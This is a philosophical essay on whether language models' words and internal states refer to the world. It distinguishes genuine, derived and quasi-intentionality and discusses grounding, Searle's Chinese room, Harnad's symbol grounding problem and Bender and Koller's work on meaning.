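# Genuine and quasi-intentionality in language models: whether their words and internal states refer to the world

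## What does it take for a word or an internal state to be about something?

Intentionality is the property of being about something. The word "Paris", a map of Paris and a tourist's belief that Paris lies on the Seine are all about a city. Most things lack this property. A pebble can lie beside another pebble, or come from the same cliff, without being about it. Philosophers have disputed for centuries what gives a word or a thought this property, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a new and difficult case. They use names, pronouns and descriptions much as competent speakers do, but they learned to do so mainly from text. When such a program prints "Paris lies on the Seine", is anything in the program about Paris, or does the aboutness come entirely from the people who wrote its training text and those who read its output?

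The modern discussion goes back to Franz Brentano, who took up a medieval scholastic term in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874) and held that intentionality distinguishes the mental from the physical. He noticed that a person can think about a unicorn even though unicorns don't exist, whereas standing next to something requires that both parties exist. For this reason he doubted whether thinking about something is, strictly, a relation at all. What a person believes about a thing can also depend on how the thing is described. The morning star and the evening star are both the planet Venus, so if Mercury orbits closer to the Sun than one, it orbits closer than the other. Yet a person may believe that the morning star is a planet without believing that the evening star is.

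Philosophers distinguish reference from content. Reference is the relation between a word or an internal state and the particular thing or kind it picks out. Content is what a representation presents as being so, and it makes the representation accurate or inaccurate. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have the same referent, but sentences containing them can differ in content. "Pegasus" has no referent, though the belief that Pegasus has two wings has content. The word "Paris" on its own is neither accurate nor inaccurate, but the sentence "Paris is the capital of Italy" is false, and it is about Paris because its first word refers to that city.

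The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) separates theories that assign contents to expressions from theories that state the facts that give expressions those contents, and calls the latter metasemantic. The dispute over language models is metasemantic. Both sides agree on what "Paris" refers to in English, but they disagree about what, if anything, makes the model's words or states (as opposed to ours) be about the things we take them to be about.

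### Why error matters

Fires regularly cause smoke, so smoke carries information about fire, and we can loosely say that smoke "means" fire. Suppose fog from a theatre's fog machine leaks into the street. Smoky air is now a less reliable sign of fire because it sometimes has a different cause, but no mistake has been made until a passer-by sees the fog and comes to believe that there is a fire. That belief must be about fire to be false, even though there is no fire in the street for it to correlate with.

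This is why philosophers treat the possibility of error as a test for any theory of content. The simple theory that a state is about whatever regularly causes it fails this test. Fires cause the passer-by's fire-belief, but convincing fog sometimes does too, so on this theory the belief is about fire-or-fog and is true even when there is only fog. Every other error would likewise count as a true belief about some broader category, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. To allow for error, a theory needs a standard that makes fire the right cause of the belief and fog the wrong one, and correlation alone doesn't provide it. So a researcher who finds a number inside a language model that rises whenever the text concerns fire needs more than that correlation to call the number a representation of fire.

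A state can misrepresent a thing only if it is about that thing. Suppose that a model prints "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". The model has made an error about the tower if it has a state that is about the tower, but not otherwise. The sentence is false by the standards of English in both cases, so its falsity doesn't show whether the model has such a state.

### Original, derived and as-if intentionality

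Some things get their standard of correctness from the people who make and use them. The computer scientist Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, compares a person who is mistaken in thinking "There is a dog in the yard" with a thermometer that wrongly shows 22 °C, which is "not mistaken but malfunctioning". The thermometer's reading is still wrong in a way that the fog never was, because people built the instrument to show the temperature and read it that way.

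John Searle gave the standard vocabulary for these differences in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), using three sentences about thirst. In the first, a person is thirsty because they have drunk nothing all day. That person wants water, and this desire is about water whether or not anyone interprets it that way. Drinking water would satisfy it. Searle called this intrinsic or original intentionality, and others call it genuine intentionality.

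Another of his cases is the French sentence "j'ai grand soif", which means "I am very thirsty". The sentence really has this meaning, but it gets it only from French speakers, so its intentionality is derived. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle thought that all linguistic meaning is derived in this way from the more basic intentionality of minds.

Someone who calls their lawn "thirsty" because nobody has watered it for a week is speaking metaphorically about the lawn's capacity to absorb water. Searle calls this as-if intentionality. The name is slightly unfortunate because it suggests a faint or partial kind of aboutness, when the lawn has none.

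More than one of these descriptions can fit the same machine. A sentence on a chatbot's screen has at least derived intentionality because it is a sentence of English, even if the remark that the chatbot "wants" to help is no more literally true than the remark about the lawn. Whether anything in the machine has original intentionality is contested. Keshet holds that language models have only derived intentionality, as part of an argument that they cannot bear moral responsibility.

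But Keshet requires more of original intentionality than Searle's label does. For Keshet, the state must have meaning "for the subject that entertains it". On a weaker and more common definition, the state only has to be about something independently of outside interpreters. A state may well meet the weaker definition without meeting Keshet's. For example, an early stage of a person's visual processing might represent an edge in front of the eyes without an interpreter, even though the edge means nothing to that stage and the person is unaware of it. From here on, "genuine intentionality" has the weaker sense, which leaves open whether Keshet's further requirement is reasonable.

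Daniel Dennett rejected the division between original and derived intentionality. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that human intentionality is itself derived from the natural selection that designed us. If he is right, then even if a model's content derives from its makers, that would not by itself set the model apart from people.

### Purpose, consciousness and understanding

Intentionality is the property of being about something, though the word often misleads people because it sounds like doing something on purpose. An intention to catch a train is an intentional state, but so are a belief about trains and a fear of trains. A woman who suddenly remembers her old school is also in an intentional state, although she did not set out to remember anything. Asking whether a model's states are about the world is therefore different from asking whether the model has aims.

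Intentionality is also separate from consciousness, as Searle's examples show. A person can feel anxious without being anxious about anything, and that state is conscious but has no intentionality. Searle believed that his paternal grandfather had spent his whole life inside the continental United States, and he held this belief for years before the thought crossed his mind. The belief was about his grandfather even while it was unconscious. One can object that an anxious person still has an experience *of* anxiety. Searle replied that the experience and the anxiety are the same thing, whereas a fear of snakes is distinct from the snakes themselves.

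Searle did connect intentionality to consciousness. He thought that a state counts as mental, and so as having original intentionality, only if it could in principle become conscious. His belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris meets this condition, unlike the insulating sheath around his nerve fibres. Dennett and Ruth Millikan, however, allow that things with no mental life can have intentional states. The connection between consciousness and content therefore needs an argument, because it doesn't follow from the definition of intentionality.

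Understanding seems to require more than a state with content. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that language models can have states and outputs that are about the world independently of interpreters. They expressly decline to claim that the models understand language, know what they mean or have any mental properties. Content may be a step towards such capacities, they write, but is probably not sufficient for them. Critics therefore can't refute their claim just by showing that a model understands nothing.

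### How a language model works

A language model is an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights that training adjusts. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which OpenAI's GPT-4 receives as "met", "aph" and "ysics". The network turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises the vectors layer by layer. A mechanism called attention mixes information from relevant earlier tokens into each vector. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the vector for "it" take up information from "class". These changing vectors are the model's internal states, or activations.

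From them the model computes a probability for every token that might come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

During pretraining, an algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token in the text and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. It repeats this over up to trillions of words. The finished model writes by selecting a likely token, appending it to the text and repeating the process.

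Pretraining produces a model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers therefore train the model further on example conversations, and then on human rankings of its answers or automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code runs.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference from this description to the conclusion that a language model only predicts tokens and so cannot represent anything else. The inference ignores post-training, which optimises the model for other things, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. The point seems right, but it only removes a quick argument against content in language models and gives no reason to think they have it.

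The phrase "trained on text" is also less accurate than it used to be. OpenAI's GPT-4V accepted images along with text in 2023, and leading chatbots now commonly do so. Developers train Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series models on records of a robot's bodily position and movements, as well as on images and language. Many other products give a language model tools to search a database, run code or operate a computer.

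### Five things called "grounding"

In much of the debate, "grounding" means whatever connects language to something firmer. Coelho Mollo and Millière found five uses of the term in the literature, and the word "dog" can illustrate all of them.

- Referential grounding connects a representation of dogs to dogs, the animals.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects "dog" to sensory or motor representations in the same system, such as a remembered image of a dog or the feel of throwing a stick for one.
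- Relational grounding connects "dog" to other words such as "pet" and "furry", either by inference or by the company that the words keep in text.
- Communicative grounding is what two speakers do when they make sure that they are talking about the same thing. One says that the dog has got out, and the other asks whether she means the neighbour's.
- Epistemic grounding connects "dog" to a store of information, for instance an encyclopedia's entry on dogs.

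An engineer who calls a chatbot's answer "grounded" because the system looked it up means the last of these, while a psychologist who uses the word may well mean the sensorimotor kind. The two could argue at length only because they use the word differently.

Coelho Mollo and Millière rule out the other kinds of grounding to show that only referential grounding is directly about reference. Connecting the word "dog" to other words leads only to more representations, never by itself to an animal. An encyclopedia entry can hardly connect the word to dogs unless the entry is already about dogs. Two speakers can't calibrate their use of "dog" unless they already use the word in some way. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that conversation still matters to reference less directly, since different speakers may connect the same word to the world differently.

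Sensorimotor grounding is a harder case. Stevan Harnad, the cognitive scientist who posed the grounding problem for older, symbol-based AI in 1990, proposed it as the solution. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that an image of a dog is one more representation, and that what makes it an image of dogs still needs explaining. If the answer is that it resembles them, then the resemblance explains what the image is about. A defender of Harnad could object that this overlooks what the senses add, since dogs cause the images by reflecting light into eyes, and nothing like that happens with a dictionary. That is a fair point about how people come to refer to dogs, but it appeals to the causal path from the animal to the eye. That path connects a representation to the world, so it is itself a candidate for referential grounding.

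Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, denies that Coelho Mollo and Millière have solved the problem for language models, but agrees with them that only referential grounding reaches things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière's definition nearly guarantees this, since it counts whatever makes representations hook onto the world as referential grounding. The definition identifies what needs explaining but leaves the explanation open, so the senses, relations among words or conversation could still be part of it.

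### Which part of the system would have the content?

Suppose someone asks a home assistant whether the dog is in the garden. The assistant's software takes a picture, a separate program labels the picture "dog", the language model receives the label as text, and the screen shows "The dog is in the garden." At least three things here might be about the dog.

The sentence on the screen has derived meaning, as any English sentence does, but whether it also has meaning that does not depend on its readers is an open question. The meaning of a photocopied page comes from whoever wrote the original. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models mostly produce new sentences, which no particular person thought or wrote, so we cannot trace their meaning to an author in the same way.

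Another candidate is the vectors inside the language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard these as more basic, because if the internal states have content of their own, the outputs they cause can get their meaning from them. A user could then misinterpret a model's sentence, as people misinterpret each other, by taking it to mean something other than what the model represented.

The content might instead belong to the whole arrangement of model, camera and software. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a later blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content in such systems belongs to the underlying model, the temporary state of the whole system, a planning component or a loop of tool use that extends over time. They do not choose between these, but suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories, in which case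 each would need a separate account.

The answer can depend on whether we consider the whole assistant or only the language model. The assistant as a whole tracks this particular dog through its camera, while the language model receives only a label, which could have come from anywhere. If the camera is disconnected, the language model may still have states about dogs in general, if it ever had them, but no part of the assistant is tracking the animal when the model prints that the dog is in the garden.

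Even if an internal state has content, that content may not match the meaning of the word the model prints. In the same post, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that training leads models to divide up the world in ways partly or wholly unlike ours, based on whatever distinctions helped with prediction or reward. The state that leads a model to print "dog" might then be about a class that English has no word for, which includes most dogs, a few wolves and certain cartoon characters.

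## What would it be to reproduce the form of reference without referring?

Suppose a chatbot uses the name "Paris" as well as any competent speaker, but nothing in it is about Paris. "Quasi-intentionality" is a natural name for this condition, but the word has no settled technical use in philosophy, so the definition here is a stipulation. A system has quasi-intentionality towards a thing if it uses words for that thing with the logical form of reference, but neither its words nor its internal states are about the thing.

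"The logical form of reference" means a handful of abilities that competent speakers have:

- Keeping track of one thing under several names. Someone who learns that Istanbul used to be Constantinople can apply what they know under one name to the other.
- Refusing the same swap inside reports of belief. Ann may believe that she is in Istanbul without believing that she is in the former Constantinople.
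- Denying existence sensibly. In the nineteenth century some astronomers looked for a planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. "Vulcan does not exist" is true, and nobody should infer from it that some planet has the odd property of not existing.
- Working out what a pronoun stands for.
- Accepting correction, which means changing what one says about a thing while continuing to talk about that thing, or switching to another thing when one had the wrong one in mind.

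Searle's thirsty lawn can't do any of this. Quasi-intentionality is therefore much narrower than his as-if intentionality, which covers anything we can metaphorically describe as wanting or believing.

The Vulcan case also shows that a missing referent isn't enough for quasi-intentionality. Urbain Le Verrier, who proposed the planet in 1859, had thoughts that referred to no planet, but they had content, and they were wrong because the sky did not match it. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that people think with concepts that have no referent, and they accuse critics of language models of assuming, without showing it, that reference is the key to meaning. Since the planet is missing for everyone who uses the name "Vulcan", quasi-intentionality in the case of an empty name has to mean that the system's states have no content of their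 own.

The definition doesn't specify what the missing relation is. People refer to Napoleon and to black holes without having perceived them. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises the question of whether reference requires the human kind of involvement with the world or whether that is only one way of referring. If there are several ways, one would have to rule out all of them to show that a model has mere quasi-intentionality.

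### Chisholm's marks

The idea that intentionality has a logical form owes much to Roderick Chisholm. In *Perceiving* (1957), he restated Brentano's thesis as a claim about sentences and gave three marks for recognising an intentional sentence.

One concerns whether a sentence implies that the thing it mentions exists. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" does not imply that there are honest men or that there are none, and neither does its denial. But "Diogenes sits in his tub" implies that there is a tub.

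Another of Chisholm's criteria concerns truth. Neither "James believes there are tigers in India" nor its denial implies anything about whether there are tigers there. Chisholm needed to include denials to exclude sentences like "He is able to visit India", which doesn't imply that the man will go, but whose denial implies that he won't.

The last mark is the failure of substitution. A sentence containing a name or description is intentional if it could be true and yet become false when that name or description is replaced with another that picks out the same thing. In 1944 most Americans knew that Eisenhower was in command. Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman, but it doesn't follow that most Americans knew in 1944 that the man who would succeed Truman was in command.

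Chisholm's marks apply to sentences that describe people, whereas a language model produces such sentences and answers questions about them. The list of abilities above applies the marks to speakers, who display them by drawing the inferences the marks allow and rejecting those they rule out. The list also includes pronouns and correction, which Chisholm's marks do not cover.

Chisholm did not think that the marks alone prove the presence of a mind. "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12" is an intentional sentence by his criteria, but we can replace it with a sentence about which keys produce which slip. He claimed that we can always do this for physical things, while for people we need either intentional sentences or special terms that we use for nothing else. We might try to replace "The chatbot thinks that Paris is in Texas" with a full description of the arithmetic inside the model,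 which would predict what it prints. But a full description of someone's neurons might also predict what they say, so anyone who takes the replacement to show that the chatbot doesn't really think has to explain why it doesn't show the same about people.

Later writers doubted that the marks distinguish even the psychological from the non-psychological. Substitution also fails in sentences about necessity. It is necessary that 8 is greater than 7, and 8 is the number of planets, but it isn't necessary that the number of planets is greater than 7. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that failure of substitution cannot supply a purely logical criterion of intentionality. Martin and Pfeifer argued in 1986 that the usual characterisations fail to distinguish mental states from physical dispositions. A magnet, for instance, is disposed to attract any iron nail nearby, whether or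 not there is one. Place examined their evidence and considered whether they had found a mark of the dispositional instead of the mental. Niel, in *Intencionalidade e Compromisso Lógico-Linguístico*, objects more generally to Chisholm's practice of explaining mental concepts in terms of semantic ones. The marks are therefore a poor test for minds, though they still describe well what a competent speaker does with words.

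### Two towns called Paris

A woman tells a chatbot that her brother Tom has moved to Paris and asks how far that is from Dallas. It answers that the distance is nearly 5,000 miles. She says she meant the Paris in Texas, and the chatbot apologises and changes its answer to about a hundred miles. She asks whether it has an Eiffel Tower, and the chatbot describes a small one with a red cowboy hat on top. When she mentions that Tom hopes to take the metro to work, it tells her there is no metro there. She then asks whether Tom, who knows that he lives in Paris, must also know that he lives in the seat of Lamar County. The chatbot replies that Paris is the county seat but that Tom may not know this.

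Every ability on the list appears in this conversation. If the chatbot has an internal state about the Texan town, that would explain its answers well. But each answer has another possible explanation:

| What the chatbot does | How it could do this without referring to the town |
|---|---|
| Accepts the correction | Written conversations contain many apologies followed by a revised answer, and "Texas" makes different numbers likely after "Dallas" |
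| Resolves "it" | The nearest suitable noun phrase is "the one in Texas", and texts that mention it also mention the cowboy hat |
| Treats "Paris" and "the seat of Lamar County" as one place | Texts use the two expressions interchangeably |
| Refuses the swap after "knows" | The inference fails for any pair of names, so the pattern is learnable without knowing what either name stands for |
| Denies that there is a metro | Texts about small Texan towns do not go on to describe metro lines |

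Whether any actual model works in either way is an empirical question. The point is only that the conversation fits both explanations.

Suppose the woman makes up two towns, both named Ostrel, one on a coast and the other inland, and then has a similar conversation about them. The chatbot can keep the two apart, follow the pronouns and refuse the swap just as before, although neither town exists. So having these abilities doesn't guarantee that the chatbot is referring to a town. A defender of the chatbot can fairly object that people talk about invented towns too, and can do so only because words like "coast" already mean something to them. The example doesn't rule out that such words mean something to the chatbot as well, so it doesn't show that a system could have these abilities while referring to nothing at all.

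The chatbot's first answer raises a different difficulty, because the same words on the screen fit three interpretations. If "Paris" referred to the French capital, the chatbot said something true, but about the wrong city. If the name somehow already referred to Tom's new home, the chatbot said something false about that place. And if the chatbot has only quasi-intentionality, it was not mistaken about either place, though its sentence was still a bad answer to the question.

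### Chalmers's quasi-beliefs

David Chalmers gives the prefix "quasi-" a precise meaning in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He describes the chatbots we deal with as quasi-agents that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He starts from interpretivism, the theory that a system believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. The interpretation has to make sense of what the system does and help predict what it will do in a wide range of cases. Chalmers uses this as a definition of quasi-belief, not as a theory of belief, and leaves open whether a quasi-belief is also a real belief. He calls this position quasi-interpretivism.

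In this sense, people have quasi-beliefs as well. Tom really believes that he lives in Texas, and he also quasi-believes it, because his behaviour makes sense on that interpretation. Quasi-intentionality, however, excludes genuine intentionality by definition, so if Tom refers to Texas, he can't have quasi-intentionality towards it. Showing that a chatbot quasi-believes that Tom lives in Texas therefore shows, at most, that it behaves as a speaker who referred to Texas would.

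Chalmers's notion of a quasi-attitude is neutral about whether mental content is present, but it is easily mistaken for a claim that content is absent. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, correctly reports this neutrality but then describes a quasi-attitude as behaviour "lacking the accompanying cognition, phenomenology, or mental content". DeVita complains that quasi-attitudes give hollow explanations, psychological only in name. This complaint has some force if quasi-attitudes lack content by definition. On Chalmers's definition, though, the content may well be present, and the explanation just doesn't depend on it.

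One reason to go beyond the neutral notion is specific to language models, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives it in a discussion of whether they could be conscious. Developers train these systems to reproduce the observable patterns of human conversation, so their behaviour has a competing explanation that animal behaviour lacks. The same applies to reference. If a system learned to talk by imitating people who refer to Paris, we would expect it to talk as if it referred to Paris, whether or not it did.

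### Is there any original intentionality to lack?

If interpretivism is true of content as well as belief, it leaves little room for quasi-intentionality, because a system that behaved in all the right ways would thereby have states about the world.

Dennett's version of the view begins with a method of prediction, the intentional stance. We treat a thing as a rational agent and work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. We then predict that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. Stich (2011) notes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* that whether something is an "intentional system" in this sense is a pragmatic matter, which we can settle without asking whether it really has beliefs. So far, Dennett's notion is about as neutral as Chalmers's. His controversial step, in *The Intentional Stance*, was to deny that there is any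 deeper fact about what a state means, which he illustrated with a vending machine.

The machine accepts quarters in the United States. A quarter puts it into a state, Q, and sometimes a metal slug does too. We count Q as a mistake when a slug causes it, because the machine's designers and installers wanted it to detect quarters. Now suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. From 1966 to 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as American quarters, and such machines cannot tell the two coins apart. If the local soft-drink company chose the machine because it detects quarter-balboas, then Q is correct when a quarter-balboa goes in and a mistake when an American quarter does, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

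Most philosophers would accept this description of a vending machine, whose intentionality is derived. Dennett extended it to people. He imagined someone who wants to sleep in a capsule until 2401 and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots, and it may come to pursue projects its builder would have hated. Anyone who holds that artefacts have only derived intentionality must say the same of the robot. But natural selection built human beings, in effect, as survival machines for genes. Dennett concluded that if the robot's intentionality is derived, so is ours, and that in both cases there may be no fact that decides between two interpretations when they fit equally well.

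One reply, based on Searle's position in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, is that derived intentionality has to come from something that already has intentionality, and natural selection has none. Searle thought that when we say the heart is *for* pumping blood, we add a purpose that the causal facts don't contain. He also argued that dropping the distinction between real and as-if intentionality would make everything mental, since we can describe even water running downhill as looking for the easiest way to the bottom. Dennett agreed that natural selection represents nothing, but replied that it can still favour a design for one effect rather than another, as it favoured hearts because they pump blood and not because they make a rhythmic sound.

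Searle seems right that "derived" is a misleading word for Dennett's idea, because a French sentence gets its meaning from people who mean something by it, and natural selection doesn't mean anything by what it produces. But Dennett could drop the word and still hold that a history of selection, rather than some further inner fact, sets the standard by which our thoughts are correct or mistaken.

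Dennett's own example also preserves a version of the distinction between real and quasi-intentionality. Suppose the machine reached Panama by accident and nobody had chosen it for anything there. He held that its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa would then mean nothing, although the machine would behave exactly like one that the company had picked for the job. So even on his view, behaviour can have the right form without the corresponding meaning, though he rejects the assumption that there must always be a sharp answer.

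A common objection to interpretation-based views is that they ascribe mental states to too many things. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that every viable interpretationist theory of belief and desire predicts that language agents (language models inside programs that let them pursue goals) have both, and that many such theories predict the same of simpler systems that do not produce language. DeVita takes results like this as a reason to reject interpretivism. He argues that although one might explain a robot vacuum cleaner's behaviour by saying that it wants to find dust, the explanation doesn't match reality.

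An interpretivist can answer Searle's water example by saying that physics already predicts where the water will go, so talk of what the water wants adds nothing. That answer doesn't exclude language models, because nobody can predict a chatbot's replies by working through its weights by hand, and talk of beliefs and goals often predicts them well. DeVita's objection also assumes that there is a further reality for the explanation to miss, which Dennett denied. And the charge sounds worse than it is if one assumes that having a belief requires consciousness. *AI Wellbeing* points out that most theories of belief don't require conscious experience.

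Chisholm's discussion of a German speaker, Karl, suggests a better objection. If Karl's word "Hund" applies to whatever he is willing to call "Hund", then it applies to a fox he mistakes for a dog, which is the disjunction problem again. If a word instead applies to whatever prompts it more often than not, and Karl believes in unicorns but the only "unicorn" he ever sees is really a horse, then his word "Einhorn" applies to horses. The obvious repair is to mention what Karl *believes* he is looking at, but the definition was supposed to do without beliefs. DeVita's own proposal, which is meant to be free of psychology, has a similar weakness. It replaces "knowing" with a mapping from a query through an information base to an output, but it describes the query as being *about* parts of that base.

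An interpretivist can accept the lesson about Karl, that a record of verbal responses isn't enough to interpret someone, since interpretivism assigns beliefs and meanings together. Dennett's own method requires considering the thing's place in the world, and the trip to Panama shows how much depends on it. But a text-only model's immediate surroundings are text, so it is unclear which surroundings an interpreter should consult, or whether they support interpreting the model's words as referring to cities rather than to words about cities.

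### Genuine, derived or merely quasi

People who disagree about language models could be defending any of three verdicts.

They may think that some of a model's states are about things whether or not anyone interprets them. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* offers some support for this view. It considers several theories of representation, including ones on which content depends on causes, on structure or on what a state has the function of tracking, and argues that language models satisfy key conditions of each, which is a weaker claim than that they satisfy all the conditions.

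Others think that a model's words refer, but only because of people. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that chains of communication do not connect ChatGPT's names to human speakers, but that its outputs can still have meaning and be true or false. On this view, the names refer derivatively, through the intentions behind the system's design rather than through such a chain. Steffen Koch, whose view the essay opposes, thinks such chains do run through the posts in the training data. Millière and Buckner warn that, even if he is right, inheriting a causal link to human usage might not be enough for intrinsic meaning.

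The remaining verdict is that a model's words and states have neither kind of intentionality. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires intentions of a kind that models cannot plausibly have. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe the worry behind such views. A model trained on text has never tasted an apple and can't sort apples from oranges, so its sentence "Apples are fruits" may have no more meaning of its own than figures that ants accidentally trace in the sand. (Other labels in the literature, such as "ersatz meaning" and "dynamic derived intentionality", belong to more specific theories.)

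Derived reference and mere quasi-intentionality can look alike, since in both cases people supply whatever meaning there is. They differ in whether a reader can misunderstand the output. Suppose the woman in the example takes "about a hundred miles" to be the distance to Paris, Kentucky. She has misunderstood the chatbot's words if they have derived reference, but if they have only quasi-intentionality, there was nothing to misunderstand, and she has merely read the marks differently from most people.

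Newly coined names challenge the view that a model's words have only derived reference, because such names have no earlier use from which to inherit their reference. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss a model that uses "Marion Starlight" as a name for Robespierre, and another case in which a model names part of a diagram. They find it easier to explain such cases by the model's intention that the name stand for Robespierre than by details of its implementation. An interpretationist would take this as direct evidence that the model has such an intention, while for Chalmers it would be evidence of a quasi-intention. Someone who thinks models have only quasi-intentionality can accept that the model has this quasi-intention and still deny that its "Marion Starlight" referred to anyone.

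## Why might learning from text alone leave reference out?

Anyone who thinks language models have only quasi-intentionality must explain why the relation to the world is missing. A common answer is that the models learn from text, and text connects words only to other words. Four well-known arguments seem to support this answer, but they reach different conclusions, and the oldest does not depend on text.

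### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. If a story said that a man ordered a hamburger, got one burned to a crisp and stormed out without paying, a program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story didn't say so. Some researchers thought the program understood the story. Searle (1980) argued against this view with a thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*.

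Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others. The people outside call the papers they pass in "stories" and "questions", and the papers he hands back "answers". His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he has no idea that any of the symbols stands for a hamburger.

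The target is "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
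3. Therefore strong AI is false.

If the argument works, running a program is never enough for understanding, but a computer might still understand because of something besides its program. Searle himself held that machines can think, because he considered brains to be machines.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, like a computer's processor, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger.

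This answer assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no part of the person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections to it. Jack Copeland points out that modules in our brains solve the tensor equations that let us catch cricket balls, although most of us couldn't solve one. David Cole imagines people asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers wouldn't be Searle's or reflect his memories, so if running the program creates someone who understands Chinese, we shouldn't expect that person to be Searle. Searle would reply that the only reason to believe in this second person is the quality of the answers, and that whether good answers are evidence of understanding is what is in dispute. That seems right, but his second premise still supports little, because his own failure to understand doesn't show that there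 is no understanding, even if we have no other evidence of any.

The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it can learn what hamburgers are by seeing and handling them. Searle notes that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough, because the robot adds causal relations to the world. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this, so to him they are still just symbols. Jerry Fodor objected that this rules out only causal connections that run through a man shuffling symbols, and that other kinds might work, though he admitted that nobody knows which. His logical point is sound, but it doesn't directly support the case for reference in a text-only model, because the robot reply starts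 from the premise that a computer cut off from the world understands nothing. It would support that case only if training on text were itself a suitable causal connection.

The robot case also shows that the argument has little to do with text. If Searle is right, a model that learned from years of video would have the same problem, because its program would still only transform one set of formal items into another.

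So far the argument has concerned understanding, but Searle also claims that the symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics", and that whatever intentionality computers seem to have is in the minds of their programmers and users. The man's ignorance shows that the symbols mean nothing to him, but it doesn't establish this further claim. Some step in his calculations might still be about hamburgers without anybody in the room being aware of it, much as an early stage of vision might represent an edge. To rule this out, Searle needs his separate view that only potentially conscious states have original intentionality.

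### The dictionary

Ten years later, Harnad (1990) asked in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* how the meanings of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. A learner who looks up one string of characters finds only more characters to look up, and never learns what any of them mean.

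In one version of the story the learner already has a first language. This is very hard but perhaps possible, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar. They use word frequencies and guesses about what an ancient people would have written about, and these guesses draw on their own language and their experience of the world. In the other version the learner has no language at all and must learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary. Harnad thinks this is impossible, and adds in a note that access to all of Chinese literature wouldn't help. That version is the closer analogy to a text-only language model, which begins training with no other language to translate into. His argument comes to this:

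1. In a purely symbolic system, every symbol leads only to other symbols.
2. Symbols can't get meaning from one another unless some of them already have it from another source.
3. So the symbols in such a system have no meaning of their own.

Harnad's conclusion is about meaning that doesn't depend on interpreters, so it bears more directly on genuine intentionality than the Chinese room does. It requires only a basic stock of words to be grounded through direct contact with the world, and the rest could be learned from text. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who is told that a zebra is a "horse with stripes", can identify a zebra the first time they see one. The word "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". On this view, a model trained on a modest number of images might gain a great deal.

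People who think that relations among representations can themselves determine meaning reject the second premise. Whether the first applies to language models is less clear than critics often assume. Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate arbitrary symbols by explicit rules, and he wrote that a neural network avoids the problem as long as it isn't meant to be a symbol system. Language models are neural networks, but he had in mind networks that learn to connect names with patterns in sensory input. The input to a text-only model is a series of numbered tokens, and the number for "horse" is no more connected to horses than the Chinese character for "horse" is for someone who can't read it. His worry therefore still applies to such a model, though it may fall outside his definition of a symbol system.

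### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the letters stand for natural language understanding), aimed their argument specifically at systems that learn only by predicting text. They call any observable realisation of language its form, whether marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people want to get across. A pair (e, i) belongs to M if someone can use e to evoke i, and understanding e means working out i from it. These intents are about things outside language. For example, someone who says "Open the window!" wants something done to a window. Bender and Koller distinguish communicative intent from conventional meaning, which an expression keeps every time people use it. When a photographer asks someone to "do a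 Napoleon", the name conventionally stands for the emperor, but the photographer wants a pose with one hand inside the coat.

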